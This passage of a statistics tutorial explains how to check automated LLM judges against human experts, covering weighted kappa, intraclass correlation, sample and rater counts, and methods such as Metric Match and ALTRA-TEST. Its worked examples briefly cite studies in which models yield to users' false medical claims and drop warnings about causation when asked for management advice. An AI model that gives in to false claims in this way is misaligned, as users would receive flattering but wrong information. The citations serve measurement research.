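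In *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018) derive this kind of estimate for any design in which each item's chance of selection is known. They use sampling weights to estimate every share in the agreement table, then put the results into the formula for kappa. They consider the estimate's slight bias negligible. For the confidence interval, they use a bootstrap, which repeats the sampling many times on a simulated population and measures how much kappa varies.

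They applied the method to two experiments in which Italy's research evaluation agency tested whether an algorithm based on citations and journal rankings could replace peer review. In the first, peer reviewers and the algorithm both scored a stratified sample of 9,199 articles out of 99,005. The agency had drawn the sample roughly in proportion to the size of each research area, so weighting left the kappas for nearly all areas unchanged. The agency had calculated its confidence intervals as if the sample were a simple random one, and the corrected intervals were generally narrower. For mathematics and informatics, the interval narrowed from 0.23–0.40 to 0.25–0.38.

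The agency had left out 1,602 articles for which the algorithm reached no clear score, a less visible change in the mix that had a larger effect. These articles may also have been hard for human reviewers. Without them, the overall kappa was 0.34. When Baccini and colleagues kept them in and gave them no credit for agreement, it was 0.23. That treatment is harsh, but it shows how much dropping hard-to-score items can raise measured agreement. Sampling weights can't correct for this if the team applies them only to the remaining items.

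The R survey package computes plain kappa and its standard error from a weighted sample, and *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* in SAS provides kappa with confidence limits. For numerical scores, *Estimating agreement coefficients from sample survey data* (2012) gives a weighted version of the concordance correlation coefficient, which is closely related to the absolute agreement ICC.

### Results for each stratum

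A team should also report how often the experts overturned the judge at each severity level. In the invented pool, the experts overturn 1% of the judge's verdicts at severity 0, 10% at severity 1, 30% at severity 2 and 5% at severity 3. These rates don't depend on how many items the team drew from each level, so readers who expect a different mix of severities can reweight them to match.

Kappa can't usefully measure agreement between the judge and the experts within a single severity level, because the judge gives every item in that level the same verdict. Observed agreement then always equals chance agreement, so kappa is exactly zero, even at severity 3, where the experts confirm 95% of the judge's verdicts. Kappa can measure agreement between two experts within a level, but it will often be low at severity 0 because almost everything there is harmless.

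Comparing kappas between models causes similar trouble. Suppose the experts overturn 10% of the flagged verdicts and 1% of the passed ones for every model. If the judge flags 8% of one model's responses and 1% of another's, its kappa is 0.88 for the first model and 0.62 for the second. The judge's flags and passes are each as accurate for the second model as for the first, but kappa is lower because harm is rarer in the second model's responses. The overturn rates are much better evidence for this kind of comparison.

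### Which population each figure describes

AgreeStat's textbook chapter on the precision of agreement coefficients distinguishes the "target subject population", to which a study's findings are meant to apply, from the subjects who took part. A report on the invented study should make the same distinction. It could give a kappa of 0.77 for the 192 responses drawn equally from the judge's four severity levels, and a separate estimate, with its interval, for all 10,000 responses.

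The population that the weighted results describe also has to match the sampling records. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) used three language models to sort texts about grants into research and non-research, then had people label a sample. It defined six strata by how the three models voted, gave texts involving more money a higher chance of selection, and automatically included the 71 largest research grants and commitments. Every sampled text has a weight, but 391 texts could not be selected because they had no positive amount of money. The weighted results can't represent those texts without a further assumption. A good report would mention such a group even if it is small.

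The agreement figure from a balanced sample is sometimes the right one to use. When a team is testing whether experts can use all four grades of a new rubric, the rare grades matter as much as the common one, and a sample that is 88% severity 0 would provide little evidence about them. The same applies to an exam for new raters. A team can also compare two automated judges on one balanced sample if it wants to know which separates the grades better, but the judge that does better won't necessarily miss less harm in the pool.

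The balanced figure may also suit a judge that will rate a different mix of responses from the pool's. For example, a company might use the judge only on responses that another filter has marked as suspicious, about half of which are harmful. Sampling from that filter's output would be better still.

The team needs the weighted figures for claims about how much harm the judge misses or whether it can replace experts across the pool. The team can reasonably use either weighted or unweighted figures to compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other, but both figures must use the same items and weights.

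### Stratified sampling to save labels

Researchers can also stratify a check of an automated judge without oversampling, to try to reduce the number of human labels needed. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, keeping the sample roughly proportional to the pool. Stratifying helped a lot with one measure of agreement but could be counterproductive with kappa.

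They worked with collections for testing search engines, in which people have already labeled how relevant documents are to particular queries. Three fairly small language models labeled the same pairs of query and document. The researchers then simulated a team that has only the models' labels and buys human labels one at a time:

1. Divide the model's labels into strata.
2. Pick a stratum with probability proportional to its size, and draw a label from it at random.
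3. Look up the human label for the same pair.
4. Recalculate the agreement and its 95% confidence interval, and stop once the interval extends no more than 0.05 on either side.

The results are averages over ten runs of each simulation. The label the model assigned was the best single feature for defining strata, because each model made more mistakes with some labels than with others. The model's confidence in its label was much less useful by itself.

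The first measure was the *mean absolute error*, the average distance in grades between the model's label and the human one. On all three collections, stratifying by the model's labels alone reduced the number of human labels needed by 12% to 76%. Adding the model's confidence raised the largest reduction to about 85%, the figure in the paper's abstract, with Qwen3 30B needing 115 human labels instead of 824. That was the best result from many combinations of model, collection and number of strata, and the researchers found stratifying with confidence less stable, so a team planning a new study shouldn't count on a reduction that large.

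For kappa, stratifying saved up to 20% on two of the collections. On the third, TREC Robust 2004, it took more labels than simple random sampling:

| Human labels needed on TREC Robust 2004 (Merlo and colleagues) | Mean absolute error: random | Mean absolute error: three strata | Kappa: random | Kappa: three strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 451 | 337 | 1,298 | 1,782 |
| Llama 8B | 1,045 | 246 | 956 | 1,282 |
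| Qwen3 30B | 824 | 257 | 950 | 1,512 |

The extra labels didn't make the estimates more accurate either. Qwen3 30B's true kappa was 0.211. Random sampling gave 0.217 on average, but sampling from three strata gave 0.130. The 0.08 error is larger than the 0.05 margin at which the procedure was supposed to stop. It is also an average over ten runs, so bad luck in one sample can't explain it. Llama 8B's kappa also came out too low, at 0.115 instead of 0.148. The stopping rule may be part of the problem, since a sample that happens to look precise ends the run early.

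Merlo and colleagues blame the unbalanced strata. More than 85% of the pairs were in the "irrelevant" stratum, and their kappa estimator needs a fair number of labels from every stratum. The invented pool is about as unbalanced, with 88% of its responses at severity 0. Proportional stratification makes the pool's estimated overall harm rate clearly more precise, but it lowers the standard error of kappa only from about 0.13 to 0.12. More than half of the remaining variance in kappa comes from severity 2, where a proportional sample has just six items. Oversampling the small strata and weighting the results is therefore probably better for estimating kappa, but the study didn't test this.

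Their estimator, which the statistician Stephen Stehman devised for checking maps, is also limited to strata defined by the labels of one of the two raters. Yilmaz and Aktaş Altunay (2020) explain in *Inter-Rater Agreement under Stratified Random Sampling Scheme* that this is because the method takes that rater's totals as known and estimates the other's from the sample. Merlo and colleagues therefore couldn't add the model's confidence to the strata for kappa, and wrote that they knew of no estimator for arbitrary strata. But the method that Baccini and colleagues had published works for arbitrary strata, including cells defined by model and severity level.

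### Choosing a sample with Metric Match

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, take a different approach to the same problem. They use other language models to find a small sample that looks typical of the pool, and have people score only that sample. The method works like this:

1. Have the judge and several other models score every item in the pool.
2. Calculate the judge's agreement with each of the other models over the whole pool, and average the results.
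3. Draw 20 random candidate samples of the size the team can afford, and calculate the same average for each.
4. Give people the candidate whose average is closest to the pool's.
5. Report the agreement between the judge and the people on that sample.

For example, if the judge's average agreement with the other models is 0.70 across the pool, a candidate sample with 0.69 is better than one with 0.55. The method assumes that a sample where the judge's agreement with the other models is typical will also be typical of its agreement with people. That assumption could be wrong if the models share mistakes that an expert wouldn't make.

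The researchers tested this on 15 sets of human scores for stories, summaries and medical texts, using each of five models in turn as the judge. Each set had 300 items, and the method could use human scores for 5 to 50 of them. Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% across four measures of agreement. The reduction was 26.7% for the ICC and 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha. On average, it needed 32.5% fewer human scores to reach the same error. In the most striking example, it needed 25 expert scores instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per score and $500 an hour.

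Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but each comparison averaged 40 trials. A real team runs its study once, and in single trials Metric Match came closer to the truth only 53.8% of the time. Its advantage also shrank as samples grew. With 50 items, the two methods were roughly even in single trials.

Unell and colleagues also compared Metric Match with a stratified sample that took equal numbers of items from each range of the judge's scores. Metric Match had the lower average error in 79.4% of comparisons. The comparison was unfair to stratified sampling because the researchers calculated agreement from the balanced sample without reweighting it to match the full set, then measured its distance from the figure for all 300 items. In the invented pool, that would mean estimating an ICC of 0.47 with a sample whose ICC is 0.81. Even so, Metric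 Match beat the unweighted stratified sample slightly less often than it beat random selection. A weighted sample might have done better still, at least with the larger samples.

Metric Match deliberately accepts a little bias, meaning that its estimate would be slightly off on average over many repetitions, in return for a smaller typical error. This is reasonable with very few human scores, because an unbiased estimate can then vary so much that it is useless. However, the usual confidence intervals no longer apply, because the team chose its sample by looking at scores related to the result.

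This matters most when a team uses the estimate to decide whether a judge is good enough. For decisions about whether agreement was above 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, Metric Match had a win rate of 0.652 against random selection, but only 0.392 against a method that scores a random sample and uses the other models' scores to correct the estimate. The tests also used a lenient ICC, the consistency form for the mean of the human and judge scores. An ICC of 0.8 in that form corresponds to only 0.67 for a single rater.

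For the invented study, Metric Match would be a poor replacement for the stratified sample. Its candidates are random samples, so they would still contain very few responses at severity 3. It is better suited to a team that can collect only a few dozen expert scores and wants one rough agreement figure for the whole pool.

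## How many items are needed?

The number of items needed depends on whether a team wants to estimate agreement between raters or show that it exceeds a minimum. To estimate a kappa of about 0.77, the team chooses the widest confidence interval it can accept, such as 0.1 on either side, and needs enough items for an interval that narrow. To show that kappa is above a minimum such as 0.60, it needs enough items for the lower end of the interval to be above 0.60 in most of the samples it might draw.

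Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for the ICC in *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*. For the second goal, they look for the smallest sample in which the lower confidence limit exceeds the minimum with a chosen probability. Researchers usually set this probability, called *power*, at 80% or 90%. The closer the true value is to the minimum, the more items the test needs, and if the two are equal, no sample is large enough.

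### An interval for kappa

The approximate standard error of kappa is:

standard error = √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, Pe is the chance agreement and n is the number of items. The square root is the standard error of percent agreement, and dividing by 1 − Pe converts it to kappa's scale. With 88.5% agreement on the 192 items in the invented study, and harmful and harmless verdicts about equally common, the result is:

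standard error = √(0.885 × 0.115 / 192) / 0.5 = 0.046

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 0.09 on either side.

| Items (invented data, 88.5% agreement, even categories) | Margin on either side | Interval for a kappa of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 192 | 0.09 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| 626 | 0.05 | 0.72 to 0.82 |

Uneven categories make the interval much wider, because 1 − Pe shrinks. In the invented pool, the judge and the experts agree on 97.4% of responses but would agree on 91.65% by chance. A simple random sample from that pool would need about 1,400 items for a margin of 0.1, compared with 157 when the categories are even. (A fuller formula, which allows for error in the estimate of chance agreement, gives about 1,300.)

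Many studies use far fewer items. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four models warn users that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. An automated judge scored 480 responses for caution from 0 to 3, with 2 or higher counted as cautious. Each model was cautious in 92% to 100% of its responses when the prompts asked for an academic analysis, but in only 7% to 18% when they asked for management advice based on the same data.

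Okumura, who has expertise in econometrics, checked the judge by scoring 50 responses without seeing its scores. The two agreed on 45, with a kappa of 0.786. The formula above gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.96, but it is rough with only five disagreements. A method better suited to small samples gives about 0.54 to 0.91, so the judge could be excellent or fairly mediocre.

The choice of items is a bigger problem than their number. All 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's answers to the management prompts, which covered only six scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge. Okumura checked none of the academic responses, although the study's main result is the difference between the two kinds of prompt. According to the paper, the check doesn't guarantee the judge's accuracy for other models and conditions. Checking six or seven responses from each of the eight combinations of model and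 prompt type would have taken the same effort and covered the whole study.

The main result is probably still right. Caution fell by more than 80 percentage points in every model, and the judge would have had to misjudge most of the academic responses to produce a drop that large. Fifty items are enough to support a conclusion about an effect of this size, but too few to measure the judge's accuracy precisely.

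### A power calculation, step by step

The medical sycophancy study, *Why LLMs Give In*, planned its check of an automated judge more carefully. It ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions, in which users pressed false claims on five models. Two people, one of them a licensed physician, then labeled a sample of the trials, and the researchers published how they had calculated its size:

1. They set a minimum kappa of 0.60 and wanted a high chance of showing that the judge exceeded it if its true kappa was 0.80.
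2. They calculated how many independent items one rater would need. They planned to draw equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic verdicts, which makes chance agreement 0.5. A kappa of 0.60 then corresponds to 80% agreement, and the formula is:

n = (zα + zβ)² × Po(1 − Po) / ((κ₁ − κ₀)² × (1 − Pe)²) = 10.82 × 0.80 × 0.20 / (0.20² × 0.5²) = 173

3. They multiplied by a design effect of 3.35, because 48 items would share each medical question.
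4. They multiplied by 0.75, because they planned to average the kappas of two raters, which is more precise than using one. (If the errors in the two kappas have a correlation of 0.5, the average has (1 + 0.5)/2 of the variance of a single kappa.)
5. The result was 173 × 3.35 × 0.75, or about 435 items.

In the formula, κ₀ is the minimum kappa and κ₁ is the value the researchers hoped for. The two z values set the risks of error. The square of their sum is 10.82 when a judge with a kappa of 0.60 should have a 5% chance of passing and a judge with a kappa of 0.80 should have a 95% chance.

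The researchers drew 480 items, slightly more than they needed, with six from each of 80 strata. The strata were the combinations of ten medical questions, two conversation structures, two grounding conditions (whether or not the model had the verified answer in its instructions) and the judge's two verdicts.

### Items that share a prompt

The design effect in step 3 comes from *clustering*. The 48 items on one medical question share a correct answer and a false claim. If the judge misunderstands the answer, it may get many of those items wrong, so the 48 items provide less information than 48 items on different questions. The usual formula is:

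design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per question and ρ is the correlation between items on the same question. For kappa, ρ is the correlation in whether the judge and the rater agree. It can be low even if some questions produce far more sycophancy than others, as long as the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

The researchers assumed a ρ of 0.05, which gives 1 + 47 × 0.05, or 3.35. The number of items needed depends heavily on that guess. At a ρ of 0.06, 480 items would be slightly too few, and at 0.10 the study would need about 740.

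More questions would have been a cheaper protection than more items. The same calculation with fewer items per question gives:

| Items per question (ρ = 0.05) | Design effect | Items required | Questions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.35 | 435 | 10 |
| 12 | 1.55 | 202 | 17 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 163 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 130 | 130 |

With 28 questions, the raters would have had to learn 18 more correct answers but could have labeled 272 fewer items. Ten questions with a ρ of 0.05 also can never provide more information than 200 independent items, however many items the researchers add.

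The same problem affects the invented study if its 192 items are four models' answers to the same 48 prompts. If ρ is 0.05, they give about as much information as 167 independent items. If ρ is 0.30, they give only as much as 101, and the margin around kappa grows from 0.09 to about 0.12. Giving every model the same prompts still makes comparisons between them fairer, so the team should keep doing this but use as many different prompts as it can. It should also record which prompt each item came from, because this is needed to calculate a correct interval.

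### Reading the result of the sycophancy check

The study's published kappa of 0.866 measures agreement between the judge and the raters' reconciled labels, whereas the power calculation was for the average of the two raters' separate kappas with the judge. Without the factor of 0.75 for averaging, the calculation would have required about 580 items.

The study gives no interval for the 0.866. With the study's design effect of 3.35, the 95% interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.95. The whole interval is well above 0.60, so the judge passes the test on this sample even if the clustering was somewhat worse than the researchers assumed.

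But that result is for a balanced sample, and the judge found sycophancy in only 4.65% of the eligible trials. If its sycophantic and non-sycophantic verdicts were equally accurate, its kappa across those trials would be about 0.53, below the minimum of 0.60. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which verdicts were wrong. Kappa would be about 0.93 if all the errors were among the sycophantic verdicts, and about 0.38 if they were all among the non-sycophantic ones. A larger balanced sample would not resolve this unless the errors were reported separately for each verdict.

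### Items for an intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the statistician Douglas Bonett derived a formula for the number of items needed to estimate an ICC:

n = 1 + 8z²(1 − ρ)²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]² / [k(k − 1)w²]

Here ρ is the expected ICC (not the correlation within a question), k is the number of raters, w is the full width of the interval and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected ICC of 0.7 and an interval 0.2 wide, or about 0.1 on either side, the formula gives:

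| Raters who score every item | Items | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 202 |
| 3 | 68 | 204 |
| 4 | 57 | 228 |
| 5 | 51 | 255 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 |

The total number of ratings, in the last column, matters more for the budget. Going from two raters to three reduces the number of items needed by 33 and barely raises the total, but the total rises steadily as more raters are added.

Bonett also suggested adding five times the ICC to the number of items when there are two raters and the expected ICC is at least 0.7, which raises 101 items to 105. The documentation for *prec_icc*, a function in the R statistics package presize, includes this correction. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, used a more accurate type of interval and got 103 items for two raters and 67 for three. The correction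 is therefore harmless but makes little difference.

The number of items depends much more on how certain the team wants to be of the interval's width and on the ICC it assumes. The formula sets the expected width, so in roughly half of all studies the interval will be wider than planned. To have a 90% chance of an interval no wider than 0.2, a team needs 137 items with two raters or 88 with three, according to the 2024 review. The team also has to guess the ICC in advance. If it plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, 101 items scored by two raters will give an interval nearly 0.3 wide, and the team would have needed 218 items for the planned width of 0.2. A cautious team should plan for the lowest ICC it considers plausible, down to about 0.5.

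Showing that an ICC exceeds a minimum usually takes more items than estimating it. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example in which two raters measure the size of patients' spleens. If the expected ICC is 0.70, showing that it exceeds a minimum of 0.60 with 80% power takes 260 patients, while estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 101.

The numbers differ so much because an interval of 0.1 on either side of 0.70 reaches down to 0.60, so with 101 items its lower end would be above the minimum only about half the time. The figure of 260 items is also higher because it is for a two-sided test, which guards against errors in both directions. A team that only wants to know whether the ICC is above 0.60 can use a one-sided test, which needs about 205 items. If the team expects an ICC of 0.80 and sets the minimum at 0.70, the one-sided test needs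 117 items, because a difference of 0.1 is easier to detect when the raters are more reliable.

### When more items don't help

Bonett's formula can give far too few items for the absolute agreement ICC, which is lower when one expert is consistently harsh. For an ICC of 0.7 and an interval 0.2 wide, it gives 68 items with three raters. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, simulated studies with up to 100 items and eight raters who scored everything. At the same ICC, none of the methods they compared produced an interval narrower than 0.2 once the variance between raters was as large as the error variance.

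Scoring more items gives a more precise estimate of how much these particular experts differ. But the ICC is usually meant to apply to experts in general, and three experts provide very little evidence about how much they differ in strictness as a group. In an invented example, 70% of the variance in scores comes from the items, 15% from the experts' strictness and 15% from other errors. Even if three experts scored an unlimited number of items, the 95% interval for the ICC would run from about 0.10 to 0.79.

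Mondal and colleagues expect the variance between raters to be smaller than the error variance in many real studies, so the problem will often be milder. A team can also limit its claim to the three experts who took part, whose differences in strictness are known from the data. But it needs more experts if its experts differ a lot in strictness and it wants to say how any qualified expert would score these responses.

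For the invented study, 192 items scored by three experts would give an interval about 0.12 wide around an ICC of 0.7, if the experts are about equally strict.

### Can the judge stand in for a rater?

A team that only wants to know whether an automated judge is as good as another human rater doesn't need a precise agreement figure. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this and finds that about 100 items are often enough.

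The test needs at least three human labels for each item, though they can come from different people. It works like this:

1. Draw items at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Take three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label and calculate alpha again.
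4. Check whether alpha fell by more than a set margin, which by default is 10% of the human disagreement.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the drop stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

For example, if alpha between the humans is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. Replacing one human with the judge must leave alpha above 0.56.

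Omar and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and could make the judge more or less accurate than the humans. Judges that were better than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Judges that were worse passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size tested.

They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111, but some of the judges that failed might have passed with more than 300.

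A pass with 100 items is therefore good evidence, but a failure is much weaker evidence, because about one in eight of the better judges in the simulations failed with that many items. A team whose judge fails narrowly should test it on more items before rejecting it.

One dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the judges that passed the test were accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the task was sorting small pictures into categories such as cats and trucks. Humans were 94% accurate on it, and expert judgments about harm are rarely that clear.

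The test can need fewer items than a precise estimate of kappa because it compares two sets of labels for the same items, and the sets share two of the three labels on each item. Much of the random variation from sampling the items therefore affects both sets equally and cancels out in the comparison.

The figure of 100 is based on simulations with four categories and six human labels per item. Omar and colleagues found that tasks with yes-or-no labels or fewer human labels need more items. They also advise against using the test when alpha between the humans is below 0.2, because the margin then becomes so wide that an uninformative judge may pass. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

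The invented study has 192 items with three expert scores each, so the team could use the test. But the result would apply only to the balanced sample. To find out whether the judge can replace an expert across the pool, the team would have to use the sampling weights when it redraws the items.

### Every group needs its own count

These numbers are all for one result from the whole sample. If the team reports a separate result for each severity level or model, each of those groups needs enough items by itself. The 192 items in the invented study give 48 for each severity level and 12 for most combinations of model and level.

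| Items in the group (invented data) | Margin around an overturn rate of 30% | Highest plausible rate if the experts overturn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 points | 22% |
| 48 | 13 points | 6% |
| 100 | 9 points | 3% |
| 192 | 6 points | 1.5% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. It shows how little a clean result from a small group means. If the experts overturn none of 12 verdicts, the judge could still be wrong about one in five. To show that fewer than 1% of the severity 0 responses are harmful, they would have to read 299 of them and find no harm in any. (Groups that the experts read completely, such as model D's eight severity 3 responses, have no sampling error, but they only describe those eight responses.)

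A separate kappa for each model would be based on about 48 items and have a margin of about 0.18, which is as imprecise as Okumura's check. An ICC for each severity level would be even less feasible. At 68 items per level with three experts, the study would need 272 items and 816 ratings, but it has only 600 ratings. The requirement would probably be higher, because the ICC is usually lower within a single level.

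Comparing models requires a separate calculation and can take many more items. In an invented example where one model produces harm in 12% of its responses and another in 16%, a study needs about 1,580 randomly drawn responses from each model to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With 150 from each, it would have the same chance only if the second model's rate were about 15 percentage points higher than the first's.

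*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for studies in which people choose the better of two responses. Such a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments for 90% power, where δ is the distance between the better model's share of the choices and 50%. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgments. This count excludes ties, which provide no evidence about which model is better.

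Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Of the model pairs with at least 200 judgments, 17.6% had a δ of 0.10 or less, so under the rule each of those pairs needed at least 263 judgments. Many studies that find no clear difference between two models have collected too few judgments. A team that finds no clear difference should report the smallest difference its sample could reliably have detected, because readers may otherwise assume that the models are equally good.

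## How many raters are needed, and who should score what?

"How many raters" can mean how many people score each item or how many different people take part. If ten experts each score a separate set of 60 items, the study has ten raters but only one rating per item. The number of ratings per item determines how far a team can trust each item's score, and the number of experts determines how well the overall result would hold up with other experts.

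### How averaging raises reliability

When several raters score the same item, their errors partly cancel in the average. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the single-rater ICC. In the invented pool, the item variance is 0.26 and the variance of the experts' errors is 0.30, so ρ is 0.26/0.56, or 0.464. Suppose that 0.05 of the error variance comes from some experts being stricter than others and 0.25 from everything else.

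| Raters averaged (invented data) | Reliability | Highest correlation a perfect judge could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column, the square root of the reliability, is useful for checking an automated judge. Even a judge that gave every response its true severity would correlate only 0.68 with a single expert's scores, because the expert makes errors. The gains from adding raters also shrink quickly. Going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.26, while going from five to ten adds only 0.08.

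The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the experts misread the same technical term, averaging their scores keeps the error.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the formula to choose their number of raters. They had 14 AI models turn a starting shape into an original drawing, then had people recruited online rate each drawing's creativity and recognizability from 1 to 5. They set the number in four steps:

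1. They chose a target reliability of 0.75 for the average rating.
2. They ran a pilot on 30 drawings, which gave single-rater ICCs of 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability.
3. Because 30 drawings give an imprecise estimate, they used the lower ends of the one-sided 95% intervals, 0.21 and 0.29.
4. They solved the formula for k, which for a target of 0.75 gives 3(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up. Creativity needed 12 raters and recognizability eight, so they collected 12 ratings per drawing for both.

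The third step kept the study from using too few raters. The pilot's estimate of single-rater reliability was 0.33, for which the formula gives only seven raters. In the full study, the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.25. At that value, seven raters would have reached only about 0.70, below the target.

Few teams could collect this many ratings from experts. Twelve ratings on each of two questions for 3,000 drawings came to 72,000 ratings. At 12 expert ratings per item, the invented study would use up its whole budget on 50 items. Under the same rule, the invented study needs four experts per item, because an average of three falls slightly short of 0.75.

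### What more items cannot average out

A team that only wants an average for the whole pool doesn't need a reliable score for every item. An expert will score some responses too harshly and others too leniently, and over many items these errors largely cancel. Scoring more items doesn't correct for an expert who is too strict about everything, because the same error recurs in each score.

If k raters all score the same n items, the variance of the mean score has three parts:

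variance of the mean = item variance / n + rater variance / k + remainder / (nk)

The remainder is everything that strictness and real differences between items don't explain. For simplicity, treat the 192 items in the invented study as a simple random sample from the pool:

0.26/192 + 0.05/3 + 0.25/576 = 0.0185, so the standard error is 0.136

| Design (invented data) | Total ratings | Standard error of the mean severity |
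|---|---|---|
| 192 items, 3 raters | 576 | 0.136 |
| 384 items, 3 raters | 1,152 | 0.133 |
| 192 items, 6 raters | 1,152 | 0.100 |

Doubling the items barely reduces the standard error because differences in rater strictness account for 90% of the variance of the mean. The mean severity in the pool is only 0.17, so a standard error of 0.136 makes the estimate very imprecise. Real experts would probably differ less than this on a pool of mostly harmless responses, but even if the rater variance were a tenth as large, it would still account for nearly half of the variance of the mean.

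All this assumes that the three experts are a sample and that the claim is about experts in general. If the claim is only about how these three would score the pool, their average strictness is part of what the study measures, so the rater term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.042.

A company whose own review board decides what it releases can reasonably use the smaller figure, since no other experts' opinions would change the decision. A paper that reports how often "physicians" find a model's answers dangerous should use the larger figure, as should a team that plans to compare this year's harm rate with one from a different panel next year.

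This way of splitting variance by source, then predicting the reliability of untried designs, is called *generalizability theory*. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Three human raters scored every request, and the variances were 0.871 for the requests, 0.145 for the raters' strictness and 0.391 for the remainder. The consistency form of the ICC was 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three, and the absolute agreement form would be about 0.62 and 0.83.

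The same tutorial shows why it helps to find the largest source of error before spending the budget. When language models did the scoring, calling one model five times with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Asking one expert to rescore the same items would have much the same weakness as calling one model repeatedly.

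### Comparing models with the same raters

Strictness largely cancels when the same experts score every model, because an expert who adds 0.3 to every score adds it to each model.

The worst plan gives each expert a different model. Suppose one expert scores 0.2 too low, another is accurate and a third scores 0.3 too high:

| Invented data | True mean severity | Each expert scores one model | All three experts score every model |
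|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 1.0 (lenient expert) | 1.23 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.2 (accurate expert) | 1.23 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 1.3 (strict expert) | 1.03 |

Model C is the least harmful but looks the worst. We can't detect this mistake from the scores, because each model was scored by a different expert and so differences between the experts can't be separated from differences between the models. With a rater variance of 0.05, the gap between two models scored by different experts has a standard error of at least √0.10, or 0.32 of a grade, however many responses each expert reads.

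Experts don't all have to score every item to avoid this, as long as each scores a fair share of every model's output. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of plan matters. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. They then simulated smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study would agree with the first, meaning that every significant difference in the first went in the same direction in the second.

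In the most stable plan, one rater scored all the systems' translations of the same document. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of agreement compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less.

This second plan is more realistic for the invented study, because a sample stratified by model and severity level will rarely contain all four models' answers to the same prompt. If the experts don't all score every item, the team can still divide the items in each of the 16 cells evenly among them.

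Some teams try to correct for strictness afterward by subtracting each rater's mean score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. It is safe only when all raters saw a similar mix of items. In the example with one expert per model, it would set all three models' averages to zero, erasing the real difference between them along with the one caused by rater strictness. It also removes the overall level of the scores, so the adjusted scores can't be used to estimate a harm rate.

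Using the same raters also doesn't remove differences in how they respond to particular models. One expert may dislike long answers, and only one model may write them. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), four audiologists rated consultations by an AI and by human audiologists without knowing which was which. Each consultation got two ratings. The AI scored 1.35 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 1.15 to 1.54).

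The published interval accounts for variation between the 58 cases but not for the choice of these four raters. An interval for audiologists in general would be wider if some of them like the AI's way of consulting more than others do. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, so it would probably still score higher with four different audiologists, but the size of its lead could change.

### More items or more ratings per item?

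With a fixed budget, each second rating of an item means one fewer new item. Findings on this trade-off seem to conflict. Riley and colleagues compared single ratings of n documents with double ratings of half as many, and found that single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. They recommend one rating per item. Two other groups of studies, which share several researchers, often found that 10, 50 or 100 ratings per item worked better.

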